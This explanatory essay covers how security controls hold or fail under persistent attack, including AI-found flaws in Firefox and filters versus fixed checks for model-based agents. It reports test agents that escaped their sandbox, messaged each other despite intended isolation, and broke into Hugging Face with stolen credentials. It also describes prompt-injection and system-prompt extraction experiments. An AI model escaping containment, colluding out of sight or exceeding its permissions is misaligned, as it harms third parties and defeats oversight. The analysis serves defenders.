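The Linux kernel's rule against user namespaces is also a hard barrier. A program without access to user namespaces can't reach a flaw that is reachable only through them, but the rule doesn't protect against flaws elsewhere in the kernel. Wang and colleagues can switch each protection on separately, but their published counts combine this rule with address randomisation, so the counts don't show which of the two caused GPT-5.5's kernel successes to fall from 22 to 8. Separate runs would be the most useful addition to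 the experiment, because they would show whether the rule stopped every model equally while address randomisation, a probabilistic barrier, stopped mainly the weak ones.

The stronger models mostly revealed attacks on the sandbox that were already possible, rather than making new ones possible. A gap that Mythos Preview used in April had been open to anyone with enough skill, so the weaker models' failure to get through it was little evidence that the sandbox was secure.

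One of the ExploitBench flaws suggests the same about protections that seem to depend on chance. Cheng and colleagues report that the publicly known exploits for it worked only some of the time, whereas Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had once discussed the plan Mythos Preview used, but dismissed it as too complex. Defenders could observe only the success rates of the exploits people had written, although a more reliable one had been possible all along.

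The amount of skilled labour needed did fall. Two experts had considered one plan too complicated to be worth trying, so the effort it required had served as a protection. Mythos Preview carried it out within 300 turns, in runs that cost about $204 each on average.

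## Where does persistence find a flaw?

A flawed check, like a sound one, usually gives the same request the same answer every time, but it answers a few requests wrongly, and its designer doesn't know which. An attacker who is refused therefore has to vary the request to search for one the check wrongly allows, because repeating it won't help.

Suppose the company replaces its permission check with one that uses a list of restricted files. Only the payroll group may open the listed file "salary", and all staff may open any file not on the list. The check treats capital and small letters as different, but the disk treats them as the same. If a warehouse worker's account requests "salary", the check denies it. If the account requests "Salary", the check allows it because that name isn't on the list, and the disk opens the salary file. Both components work as documented, and the edge condition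 exists only because they interpret the same name differently.

A six-letter word can be capitalised in 64 ways, and 63 of them open the file. An engineer who tests the check by asking for "salary" from the wrong account will be refused and conclude that the check works. Trying variations would lead an attacker to the gap almost at once, even if they hadn't suspected it. A model that had read both manuals could predict the gap and succeed on the first attempt, so longer reasoning can sometimes replace many guesses.

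Most edge conditions are harder to hit because they depend on several things at once. A server with 20 settings, each either on or off, has 1,048,576 configurations, and an engineer who switches on one setting at a time tests 20 of them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a 15-year-old flaw that appeared only when unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser occurred together. Another flaw appeared only in tables with more than 65,535 rows, the largest number that fits in 16 bits, and automated tests had missed it for years.

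Saltzer and Schroeder recommended fail-safe defaults, which would remove the capital-letter problem without anyone having to predict it. A check that allowed only listed files would refuse "Salary" like any other unlisted name.

### Five types of flaw

The capital-letter gap is a coding error, but controls also fail for other reasons. The table sorts common flaws by which premise they violate in the argument for a sound check.

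| Type of flaw | Example on the file server | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | The check and the disk read a file name differently | The check as built does what its specification requires |
| Misconfiguration | An administrator switched the check off for a repair and forgot to switch it on again | The same premise, but the fault is in the settings rather than the code |
| Excess permissions | The chat assistant's account can open every document | The specification forbids everything the company wants forbidden |
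| Exposed credentials | A payroll password sits in a shared document | The check relies on facts that only the right person can present |
| Unchecked route | Last month's backup is on a machine with no permission check | Every route to the file passes through the check |

The remaining premise, that the attacker can't alter the check or its settings, often fails because of one of these flaws. For instance, an attacker who steals an administrator's password can add any account to the list.

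The types overlap. An administrator who gives an account too many rights by mistake creates both a misconfiguration and an excess permission. The distinction still matters for the repair, because a programmer can fix a coding error once for every customer, but only someone inside the company can know that the chat assistant's account has too many rights.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on tasks based on ExploitGym. The agents left the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face from a third party's server.

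Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew which model had driven the attack. Eleven days later, it published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) reprinted the reconstruction's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The summary covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of one action every 22 seconds.

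Most of those actions achieved nothing, and Hugging Face said they "failed" and went "nowhere" (Fortune, 2026). The agents also took a long time to get in. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). They carried out 4,914 actions in the two days before that, more than a quarter of the total, and 7,677 on 11 July itself, or about one every 11 seconds (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026).

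The 17,600 actions are only those Hugging Face could recover from logs, so the true number may be higher. They include steps such as listing the files on a server or decoding a reply, so the figure doesn't measure attempts, meaning complete tries against a control. The 6,280 groups may be closer to the number of attempts, but they don't match that definition either.

Hugging Face's reconstruction describes a single agent. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research later examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices and found many more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. The recovered actions average only about 25 for each of those 700 agents,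 so the attack as a whole could be persistent without any single agent being especially persistent.

The message exchange let each agent build on what others had tried, which parallel copies normally cannot do. METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the rest.

Hugging Face and METR also disagree about the agents' goal. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked. METR's conclusion has better evidence because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had only the traces of their actions.

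### Which weaknesses gave way

All five types of flaw played a part. The agents got in through two weaknesses in the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets uploaded by its users. One was an unchecked route, because the software restricted which remote addresses a dataset could draw on, but as noze explains, the restriction didn't cover files on Hugging Face's own machine, so the agents could read some of them. The other was a coding error that let text in a dataset's settings run as a program.

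The agents got much further by using exposed credentials. The files they read contained passwords and access tokens, and later they found a key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign proofs of identity. With that key, they could issue valid proofs themselves instead of stealing them.

One stolen credential belonged to a shared account with administrator rights over several clusters (groups of servers that run as one system). noze attributes those rights to a configuration error and considers them more useful to the attackers at that moment than any unknown software flaw in the chain.

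The agents did limited damage considering how far they got. According to Schneier's extract, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test. They could also have changed Hugging Face's source code, but the company found no unauthorised changes.

Hall (2026), in *Ordinary Weaknesses, Machine-Speed Consequences*, calls each of these weaknesses a well-understood failure with a well-understood fix, and describes Hugging Face's repairs as entirely conventional. The company closed the two paths through its dataset software, gave each cluster its own credentials and improved its alerts. Its engineers said a skilled person could have found and used the same weaknesses, and that the difference was the scale of the search. The agents tried many routes, switched to another channel when one was blocked, and went back to old leads.

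This is the victim's own assessment, and it is hard to test because nobody knows how many actions a skilled human team would have needed. A good team might have recognised the promising routes sooner and made far fewer attempts. The record shows that a search with a high failure rate was enough, but it doesn't establish that so many attempts were necessary.

### Why so many failures did no harm to the attack

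An attack with several steps becomes much easier if the attacker doesn't have to repeat the steps that have already succeeded. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an attempt at any of them succeeds 1% of the time. If each success is permanent, the attacker needs 100 attempts on average for each step, or 300 altogether. If any failure sent the attacker back to the beginning, all three steps would have to succeed in a row, which has a one in a million chance, so the attacker would need about a million attempts on average.

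A stolen credential works until it expires or somebody cancels it, so the agents could fail repeatedly without losing the access they had already gained. David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, made a similar point in SC Media. He wrote that a person has to decide how long a target is worth pursuing, while an agent can take thousands of actions to find out which approaches don't work.

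Hugging Face ended the attack partly by cutting off the agents' access, cancelling the credentials and rebuilding the machines they had taken over. Credentials that expire within minutes would do some of this automatically. Having to steal a new one every few minutes would make a long search much harder for an attacker.

### Did any sound barrier give way?

A control's failure would be evidence against the claim that effort alone can't defeat a hard barrier only if the number of requests caused it, rather than a flaw that existed before the agents arrived.

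In every failure in the published accounts, the check worked as its designers had specified. The agents had obtained the genuine signing key, without breaking the mathematics of the signature, so the servers that checked proofs of identity correctly accepted their signatures. The permission check on the clusters correctly treated the shared account as an administrator. The address restriction didn't apply to local files, so the agents were able to get round it.

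The flaw that let dataset settings run as a program is different, because the software itself failed to keep data and commands apart. OpenAI's test environment also had a software flaw. OpenAI intended the environment as a hard barrier, but as far as the accounts show, the agents got past it by finding an error in how it was built. If that software had contained no errors, further attempts would have found nothing there.

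Persistence therefore affected whether the agents found the weaknesses but didn't change the checks. This fits the claim about hard barriers but isn't a strong test of it, because accounts of a break-in naturally focus on the controls that failed. A count of the actions each control blocked would be better evidence about the ones that held. The accounts also come largely from the companies involved, and noze notes that no outside forensic team had confirmed Hugging Face's reconstruction.

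Firefox provides better evidence of a control holding. The browser runs each website in a restricted process, so a malicious page must escape into a more privileged process before it can reach the rest of the computer. In recent years, researchers had found several escapes that worked by altering shared template objects in the privileged process. Mozilla stopped fixing these one by one and froze the templates by default. When it later had models search for escapes, their logs showed many attempts to alter the templates, and the freeze stopped them.

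Mozilla doesn't say how many attempts there were, and models may yet find a way to unfreeze a template. But freezing the templates removed a whole class of flaw, leaving the models none of the variations that an attacker could still find after each separate repair.

### AISI searches its own cloud platform

A defender can use the same kind of search before an attacker does. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Engineers there used several models to look for weaknesses in a copy of the institute's own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the original but no real data. The engineers assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work.

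AISI tried three methods:

- A coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible weaknesses.
- An autonomous agent worked inside the platform and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read.
- A security specialist directed a model step by step, approved each action and followed up the most promising leads.

Reading the code was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time. It produced the most reports of serious flaws, but only experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered. Many of the flaws turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Some reports described the engineers' deliberate choices, and others described problems that a different part of the code already prevented.

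Both methods that let a model act on the running platform found a serious misconfiguration in how the platform isolated users from each other. An ordinary user could combine five steps to impersonate other users and reach their data, without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

One model found this route for less than £150 in tokens. An attacker would also have to pay for runs that failed, but AISI spent under £1,000 on tokens for the whole project, including every model and every failure. Staff wages must have come to far more, so the token cost is a better guide to what an attacker would pay than to what a defender has to spend.

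The test favoured the attacker by starting it with a researcher's account, which an outsider would first have had to get. It also covered only one platform, and the people who searched it knew it well. But AISI is technically capable, and its engineers did not know the route existed. A company with fewer specialists could easily have a similar one.

### What models found in Firefox

Firefox is a harder target than most company platforms, because Mozilla and outside researchers have been testing it for decades. Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security flaws in Firefox each month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026.

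Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 flaws, and Mozilla fixed those 271 in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by other means. The models Mozilla used therefore found roughly 345 flaws, or four in five.

After the announcement, SecurityWeek pointed out that the official list of vulnerabilities credited only three to Claude, and inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor. Mozilla later explained that it groups flaws found by its own staff under a few entries, and published its severity ratings, which were high for 180 of the flaws, moderate for 80 and low for 11.

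A high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could take over a computer with that flaw alone. Mozilla bases the rating on how the browser crashes and doesn't usually build an attack to test whether the flaw can be exploited. Most real attacks on Firefox need several flaws, one to run code in the restricted process and at least one more to get out of it. So the 180 flaws are serious defects that an attacker might have been able to use, but the number of complete attacks they would have allowed is unknown.

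Finding flaws depends as much on the method as on the model. Mozilla's early experiments, in which older models such as GPT-4 read the code and reported what looked wrong, produced too many false alarms to be useful. In the later system, a model had to write and run a test case to show that the flaw was real. AISI's agents also gave more reliable results when they could act on the live platform than when they only read the code. A model that can test its guesses discards the bad ones itself, and an attacker's model can do the same with any copy of the software it can run.

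### The cost of the next flaw

A search that finds hundreds of flaws in one month may find fewer in the next. The best measurements of how quickly new flaws become harder to find come from fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of slightly altered inputs to software and checks for crashes.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested almost 300 open-source programs with two widely used fuzzers. They report that finding the same flaws twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but that each additional flaw multiplies the number of machines required if the time stays fixed.

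They illustrate this with Google, which was fuzzing software on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose a month on 25,000 machines turns up nothing new, and Google then uses 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five critical flaws. Once Google fixes them, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need at least 250 million machines to find five more in a month. If a hundredfold increase yields five flaws, each new flaw takes about 2.5 times as many machines as the last.

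An attacker tends to find the easiest flaws first. Suppose one flaw shows up once in a thousand random inputs, another once in ten thousand, a third once in a hundred thousand, and so on. An attacker who tries a thousand inputs will probably find only the most common flaw. Each tenfold increase in inputs should then reveal roughly one more.

Böhme and Falk recorded fuzzing runs lasting between six hours and three months, then calculated how the results would have looked at the higher speeds that more machines would provide, assuming the machines cooperate perfectly. Their direct evidence on vulnerabilities comes from 25 programs with at least one known flaw each, so extending it to millions of machines is a long extrapolation. However, their counts of how much of each program the fuzzers reached follow the same curve and cover far more programs.

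The first regularity means that if a company has found a flaw but not yet repaired it, an attacker with the same tool can find it with little effort. The difficulty of finding new flaws protects software only if its owner has already fixed the ones that are easy to find.

### Do language models change the curve?

Böhme and Falk's result applies to running the same fuzzer with more computation. A different tool has a different chance of finding each flaw. Random inputs might trigger a particular error once in a billion billion tries, while a model that reads the code could detect that two functions use different sizes for the same table and write an input that triggers the error.

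Years of fuzzing Firefox had missed flaws that models then found in a few months, including one that was 20 years old. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, compared with 271 from Mythos Preview two releases later. If the search had only continued as before, with each new flaw taking more effort to find than the last, a jump of that size would have been very unlikely.

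The better model was only part of the reason for the jump. In the meantime, Mozilla had also built its own testing system, run it on many machines at once and involved more than 100 people in writing and reviewing fixes. Its accounts don't give the cost of either search, so they can't show how many more flaws Mozilla found for each extra dollar it spent.

It is less clear whether the curve also has a gentler slope for a given model. AISI's tests on practice break-ins suggest that it may not, because each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Böhme and Falk found the same kind of curve for fuzzers. But AISI measured success on a fixed set of tasks, which is a different problem from finding new flaws in a large program. Researchers could settle this by running one model on one version of a browser, doubling the budget several times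 and counting the new flaws at each stage.

Until somebody does that, the most plausible reading is that each model needs more and more effort to find another flaw, and that a better model starts again from a lower level of effort. An attacker using last year's model will find very little in software that the defender has searched with this year's. If the attacker has the newer model, they could find a great deal, even in software that the defender has searched thoroughly.

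### Are there few enough flaws to find them all?

Mozilla wrote in April that the number of defects is limited and that finding every one of them is becoming possible. Its main argument is that attackers lose an old advantage if models can find everything that the best people can. In the past, skilled people could find flaws that automated tools couldn't, so an attacker could spend months of expert work on a single flaw and be fairly confident that the defender had missed it.

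Mozilla also reported that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model found. It doesn't expect future models to discover kinds of flaw that nobody can understand, because people designed Firefox in separate parts so they could reason about it.

The opposing case begins with the theory of computing. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether vulnerabilities could be mathematically dense. Fractions are dense on the number line because there is always another one between any two, and nobody could remove them all one at a time. The paper also draws on the proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running (the halting problem). For similar reasons, no tool can always determine correctly whether a program contains a flaw.

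These results cover all possible programs, but a defender has to deal with only one. They don't rule out proving that a particular program is correct, as the seL4 project did for its kernel. But seL4's verified code is short, whereas Firefox contains decades of older code that Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite. Software like that could have a finite number of flaws and still have more than anyone will ever find.

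Two independent searches could give a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If each finds 100 flaws and 80 are the same, the total is probably around 125. If only five are the same, it is more like 2,000. The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. It is too low when some are much harder to find than others, because both searches will tend to find the easy ones. Mozilla's system removes duplicates, but neither of Mozilla's accounts gives the number of duplicates. That number would be more informative than the 271 about how many flaws remain.

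In May, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws, and its programmers keep adding code. Suppose they introduce 20 new flaws a month and a monthly search finds half of all those present. The number left after each search will settle at 20. If the search finds 90%, it will settle at about two. A defender can therefore keep the number of flaws small without ever eliminating them all, and Mozilla plans to scan each change as it arrives. In its April article, Mozilla warns that flaws might multiply faster than anyone can find them if AI tools write code too complicated for people to understand.

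The argument that flaws are finite is weakest for misconfigurations, excess permissions and exposed credentials, because administrators can create new ones whenever they add an account or connect two systems. Finding these flaws in one organisation also does less to protect others. A repair to Firefox protects everyone who installs the update, but another company that has given a shared account too many permissions, as Hugging Face did, must find the mistake itself.

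## What if the control is itself a model?

A programmer who finds the capital-letter gap in the permission check can fix it permanently. The AI filter in front of the company's chat assistant can't be fixed this way because it is a trained model, with no written rule to correct. It bases each decision on the text of the question, which the attacker writes.

Suppose the assistant can also email documents that the company wants to keep internal. The company could use a few lines of code to allow emails only to its own addresses. An attacker can't get past that code by inventing a story, because it checks only the address, and an email to an inside address is no use to an outsider. If the company instead uses a filter that blocks suspicious-looking emails, the attacker can keep the outside address and change the story until an email gets through.

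Code can check amounts and permissions in the same way. In Hong and colleagues' examples, a refund above $50 needs approval, and a flight cancellation goes ahead only if the ticket belongs to the person asking. Such a rule can still be badly chosen, since the refund rule doesn't prevent ten refunds of $49. But rewording the request doesn't change the amount or who owns the ticket.

### Can a filter be strong enough?

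The company might hope to solve the problem by training a better filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that this approach has a limit. Their main argument has four premises:

1. The filter uses much less computation than the model it guards.
2. The filter's designers can try out the model, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings.
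3. The filter lets nearly all innocent requests through.
4. Some mathematical puzzles are quick to create but take a set minimum amount of computation to solve. This is a standard assumption in cryptography.

They conclude that there are models for which an attacker can easily write harmful requests that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

Giving the filter as much computing power as the model has would make the first premise false, but it would be expensive. The company could also use a filter that capable in place of the model, and would then need something to guard the filter.

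In December 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* brought the argument to a wider audience, but its headline goes further than the proof. Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist, and they call the behaviour of the one they construct contrived. The proof doesn't show that the filter on a particular chat assistant has a gap of this kind, or how many attempts an attacker would need to find it.

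Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses often become real. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once looked purely theoretical. Quanta Magazine also reports that another team used the difference in computing power to get forbidden answers past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

The second premise is no longer true of every filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that bases its decisions partly on the guarded model's internal activity. The proof doesn't cover that system, but an attacker might still get past it.

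The permission check on the salary file also uses far less computation than a language model. This doesn't weaken the check, because it has no text to interpret.

### Nine set-ups and 20,000 attacks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured how long different protections last against a persistent attacker. The researchers put three secret codes in a chatbot's written instructions and had an attacker model try to extract them in rounds of ten attempts. After each round, the attacking program kept the five best attempts for the model to rewrite and also tried new approaches. Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both chatbot and attacker, with its built-in safety filters off.

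The table shows when each set-up first suffered a serious leak, which usually meant that all three codes came out in one reply.

| Protection | First serious leak |
|---|---|
| None | By round 9 |
| List of suspicious phrases plus an AI classifier, applied to each question | Round 39 |
| Written orders never to reveal the codes | Round 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | Round 84 |
| A statement that the company's instructions outrank the user's | Round 247 |
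| Security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions | Round 277 |
| All five of these together | None in 500 rounds, but minor leaks |
| Fixed rule that blocks any reply containing text from the instructions | None in 500 rounds |
| The fixed rule plus the other five | None in 500 rounds |

The exact order in which the five broke may be partly luck, but a test that stopped after 25 rounds would have found no serious leak in any of them. It would also have given little warning, because leaks typically stayed minor for a long time and then became serious within a single round.

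The five protections did much better together. Each had failed within 2,770 attempts when used alone. When all five were combined, only 23 of 5,000 attempts produced any leak, and the scores were too low for any of those leaks to include a complete code.

The list of suspicious phrases is ordinary code that always returns the same result for the same input. It still failed, because there are endless ways to phrase a request. Code makes a strong barrier only if it checks something that the attacker can't change without giving up the goal.

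By that standard, the fixed rule on replies is weaker than its perfect record suggests. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, a total that matches three of the six runs they describe. But they detected leaks by searching each reply for exact text from the instructions, and the rule searched for the same text to block replies, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret would escape both searches. Most of them also work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

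The experiment is good evidence that protections relying on a model become less effective under repeated attack, but much weaker evidence that no information got past the fixed rule. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the model's instructions altogether. This is a better protection than either, because a chat assistant that has never seen the payroll password can't reveal it, however cleverly someone asks.

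### Fixed checks around the model

If a model reads other people's documents, someone can also hide instructions in one, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures for how often prompt injection succeeds against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every situation had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The slower rise suggests that some situations were much harder than others, but going from one attempt to a hundred still raised the success rate more than thirteenfold.

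In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues compared seven designs that assume the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person. In most of them, ordinary code outside the model checks each action before it takes effect, as in Anderson's reference monitor.

Several of these systems attach labels to data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains how the labels spread. Suppose the assistant writes a summary from the salary file, which only the payroll group may read, and the staff handbook, which everyone may read. The summary inherits the stricter label, so the code lets the assistant send it only to the payroll group. Another label records whether the data came from a trusted source. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, the code can require a person's approval before the assistant makes a payment. The email's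 wording doesn't affect either label.

All seven designs control actions, but Narisetty and colleagues credit only three with full coverage of confidentiality. Actions are easier to control than information because each action goes through one place, such as the function that sends an email, where code can check the address and the attachment. Information can leak without any forbidden action. If an assistant books a meeting room only when a certain salary is above £50,000, anyone who can see the room calendar learns something about that salary. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two indirect leaks of this general kind in CaMeL, one of the seven designs. Checks on actions also don't stop a document from making the assistant write a misleading summary.

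Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated banking, messaging and office tasks. Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The test used one weak model and one type of tailored attack, and the authors' company builds security tools on the same principle. The office tasks added nothing to the comparison, because no attack on them succeeded even without Progent. Narisetty and colleagues point out that twelve published protections of the older kind, which work on the model or its text, also looked strong until researchers designed attacks against them, and most of the twelve then failed more than 90% of the time.

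### What fixed checks cost

In the Progent test, the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a model. The completion rate fell by more than half for messaging tasks but was unaffected for banking tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which systems with fixed checks completed up to 30% fewer tasks, but they consider the comparison unfair. Those studies didn't let the protected agent ask anyone for approval, whereas companies that use unprotected agents usually have a person approve every important action. When Kolluri and colleagues counted only tasks completed without approval, the protected agents did better. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24% of tasks and an agent with basic labels completed 36%. Their own design, which tells the model about the labels so that it can take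 them into account when planning, completed 59%.

The design also lets a person approve a whole document instead of each action, so an email containing ten jobs needs only one approval. This reduces the risk that people get tired of the requests and stop reading them. However, someone who approves a malicious email approves all ten jobs, so the attacker gains more from a single deception.

Hong and colleagues found no loss of function when they added fixed checks to agents with narrow jobs. An in-car assistant completed 72% of its tasks with the checks and 59% without them. They suggest that a refusal message naming the broken rule helps the agent find a permitted way to finish the task. An attacker could learn the rule from the same message, but knowing that only a ticket's owner can cancel it would not by itself let the attacker cancel someone else's ticket.

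The difference from Progent probably comes from the type of work. An airline agent has a few tools and a written policy, so an engineer can list what it may do. A general office assistant often has to act on what a stranger's email says, which is what the checks are meant to prevent.

### When a model writes the rules

Writing permissions for every task is tedious, so many systems leave it to a model. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested this on 372 access rules in plain English. When they simply asked a model to turn each rule into code, 15.3% of the results passed every check. Breaking the job into steps, with automatic tests and repairs, raised the pass rate to 50.3%.

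Some of the failures may have been harmless, because the checks covered coding style as well as correct decisions. The errors in rules that forbid something are more worrying. The simple method got 62.5% of these rules wrong, and the longer one got 12.5% wrong. Another typical mistake was to turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. On the file server, the same mistake would turn "the payroll officer for this department" into every payroll officer, and the permission check would enforce that wrong rule exactly as written.

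People can review rules that a model writes once, but they can hardly review rules it writes anew for each task. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) gives the example of Conseca, where fixed code enforces a policy that a model generates as needed, so the policy can vary from one run to the next.

Progent's model can also widen the agent's permissions during a task, after reading text that an attacker may have written. The attacker's wording can then affect the decision again, at the earlier step where permissions are set. Narisetty and colleagues aimed their tailored attack at this weakness. They suspect it did badly because the mild wording meant to get past the model writing the policy also made the agent less likely to follow the attacker's instructions, so a better attack might still work.

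*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that existing systems typically accept the model's translation without validating it. In *ActGov* (2026), by contrast, the model can only propose a policy. Software then searches for any case where the policy would violate a required property, and the system adopts the policy only if no such case exists. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) also combines model-written policies with formal verification. On a medical-records benchmark, its policies covered substantially more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded rules did. This use of models is promising, but as with the seL4 proofs, somebody still has to choose the right properties to verify.

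### What filters can do that fixed rules can't

Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for airline, in-car and medical agents, and judged that code could enforce 93 of them. Most of the other 33 concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a procedure or common sense. For example, one rule forbids an airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could check for the word "compensation", but it would miss a request to be "paid back for the delay".

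Intent is even harder to put into code, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning a biological weapon could ask the same question about how a virus spreads. A filter can at least take the rest of the conversation into account.

Filters can also stop many attempts. OpenAI's filters blocked every openly worded request for an exploit in the ExploitGym test. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack several versions of Anthropic's filters, which guard against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An older version had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, or about one in 53,000. A newer version, which judges each answer together with the question, had two in 226,000, or about one in 113,000. The improvement could be luck, since a filter with the old failure rate would do that well about one time in five.

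The final version flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is a strong result, although it comes from the filter's own developer. Experts with automated tools found such a method against an intermediate version, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

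An attacker who disguises requests and replies to get past a filter may also get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises, and Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

A suspicious request can also lead a provider to investigate the account and ban it. This raises d, the chance in the earlier formula that a failed attempt ends the attack. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked several accounts over biological research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, but couldn't be certain that anyone intended harm.

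Reviewing a whole account can reveal a dangerous project that isn't visible in a single exchange. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that someone can divide such a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. But banning the account may not end the attempts. In one case, Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities, and the same people repeatedly tried to return through services that keep no data (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*).

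Providers also have to consider users they ban by mistake. In November 2026, Google responded to complaints about a developer's suspended account, which its automated security systems had flagged in error for reasons unrelated to AI. Google said it normally warns people who break Gemini's rules and then disables only their access to Gemini, not their whole Google account (NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*).

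### When a filter can be the only barrier

It is reasonable to rely on a filter alone if the harm lies in the meaning of the text and an occasional failure is tolerable. For example, a shop that doesn't want its chatbot to be rude can't check for rudeness the way it would check an address or an amount, and one rude reply in 50,000 won't ruin the shop.

Advice on biological weapons meets the first condition but not the second, because a single detailed answer could be disastrous. No fixed rule can recognise every dangerous answer, so a provider whose model has this knowledge will probably need a filter. The provider shouldn't rely on the filter alone. It can also restrict who may use the model and investigate suspicious accounts.

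A filter should never be the only barrier protecting a particular file, payment or password, because ordinary code can control access to all three. The company's chat assistant breaks this rule because its account can open the salary file, so only the filter keeps an attacker from getting it.

The company could instead have the assistant open documents with the permissions of the person asking. A visitor to the public website would then get only public documents, however they phrased the question. The company could keep the filter to catch abusive messages, where a mistake would do very little harm.

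## When do cost, attempt limits and detection stop a persistent attacker?

A company that uses fixed checks wherever it can will still have some controls that a patient attacker could get past. A few employees will log in with passwords, and the server's software will contain flaws that nobody has found. These weaker controls protect the company only if the attacker gives up, runs out of attempts or gets caught first.

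### The dispute over friction

Carlini and colleagues base their warning about friction on how quickly models running at large scale get through tedious steps. For example, a published software patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Turning that information into a working attack used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, which gave users time to install the patch. Mythos Preview built such an attack for one old Linux flaw in under a day, for less than $2,000.

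Anthropic therefore advises companies to repair internet-facing software within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and calls a two-week approval process for repairs a security risk in itself. Attackers begin scanning for vulnerable machines within 15 minutes of a new flaw's announcement, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026).

This kind of friction has clearly lost value, but the attacker does most of that work on their own computers, and it is less clear that friction on the defender's machines has lost value too. Anthropic says it ordered its advice by which controls it had seen hold and which it had seen degrade, but it gives no measurements for rate limits or extra hops between machines.

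Carlini and colleagues also report evidence for the other side. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans, the kernel's layered defences had kept it from turning any of them into a working remote attack. Its only successful attacks on the kernel started from an account already on the machine and combined two, three or sometimes four flaws. This doesn't settle the dispute, because they don't say whether the remote attacks were stopped by hard barriers or by defences that are merely tedious to get past.

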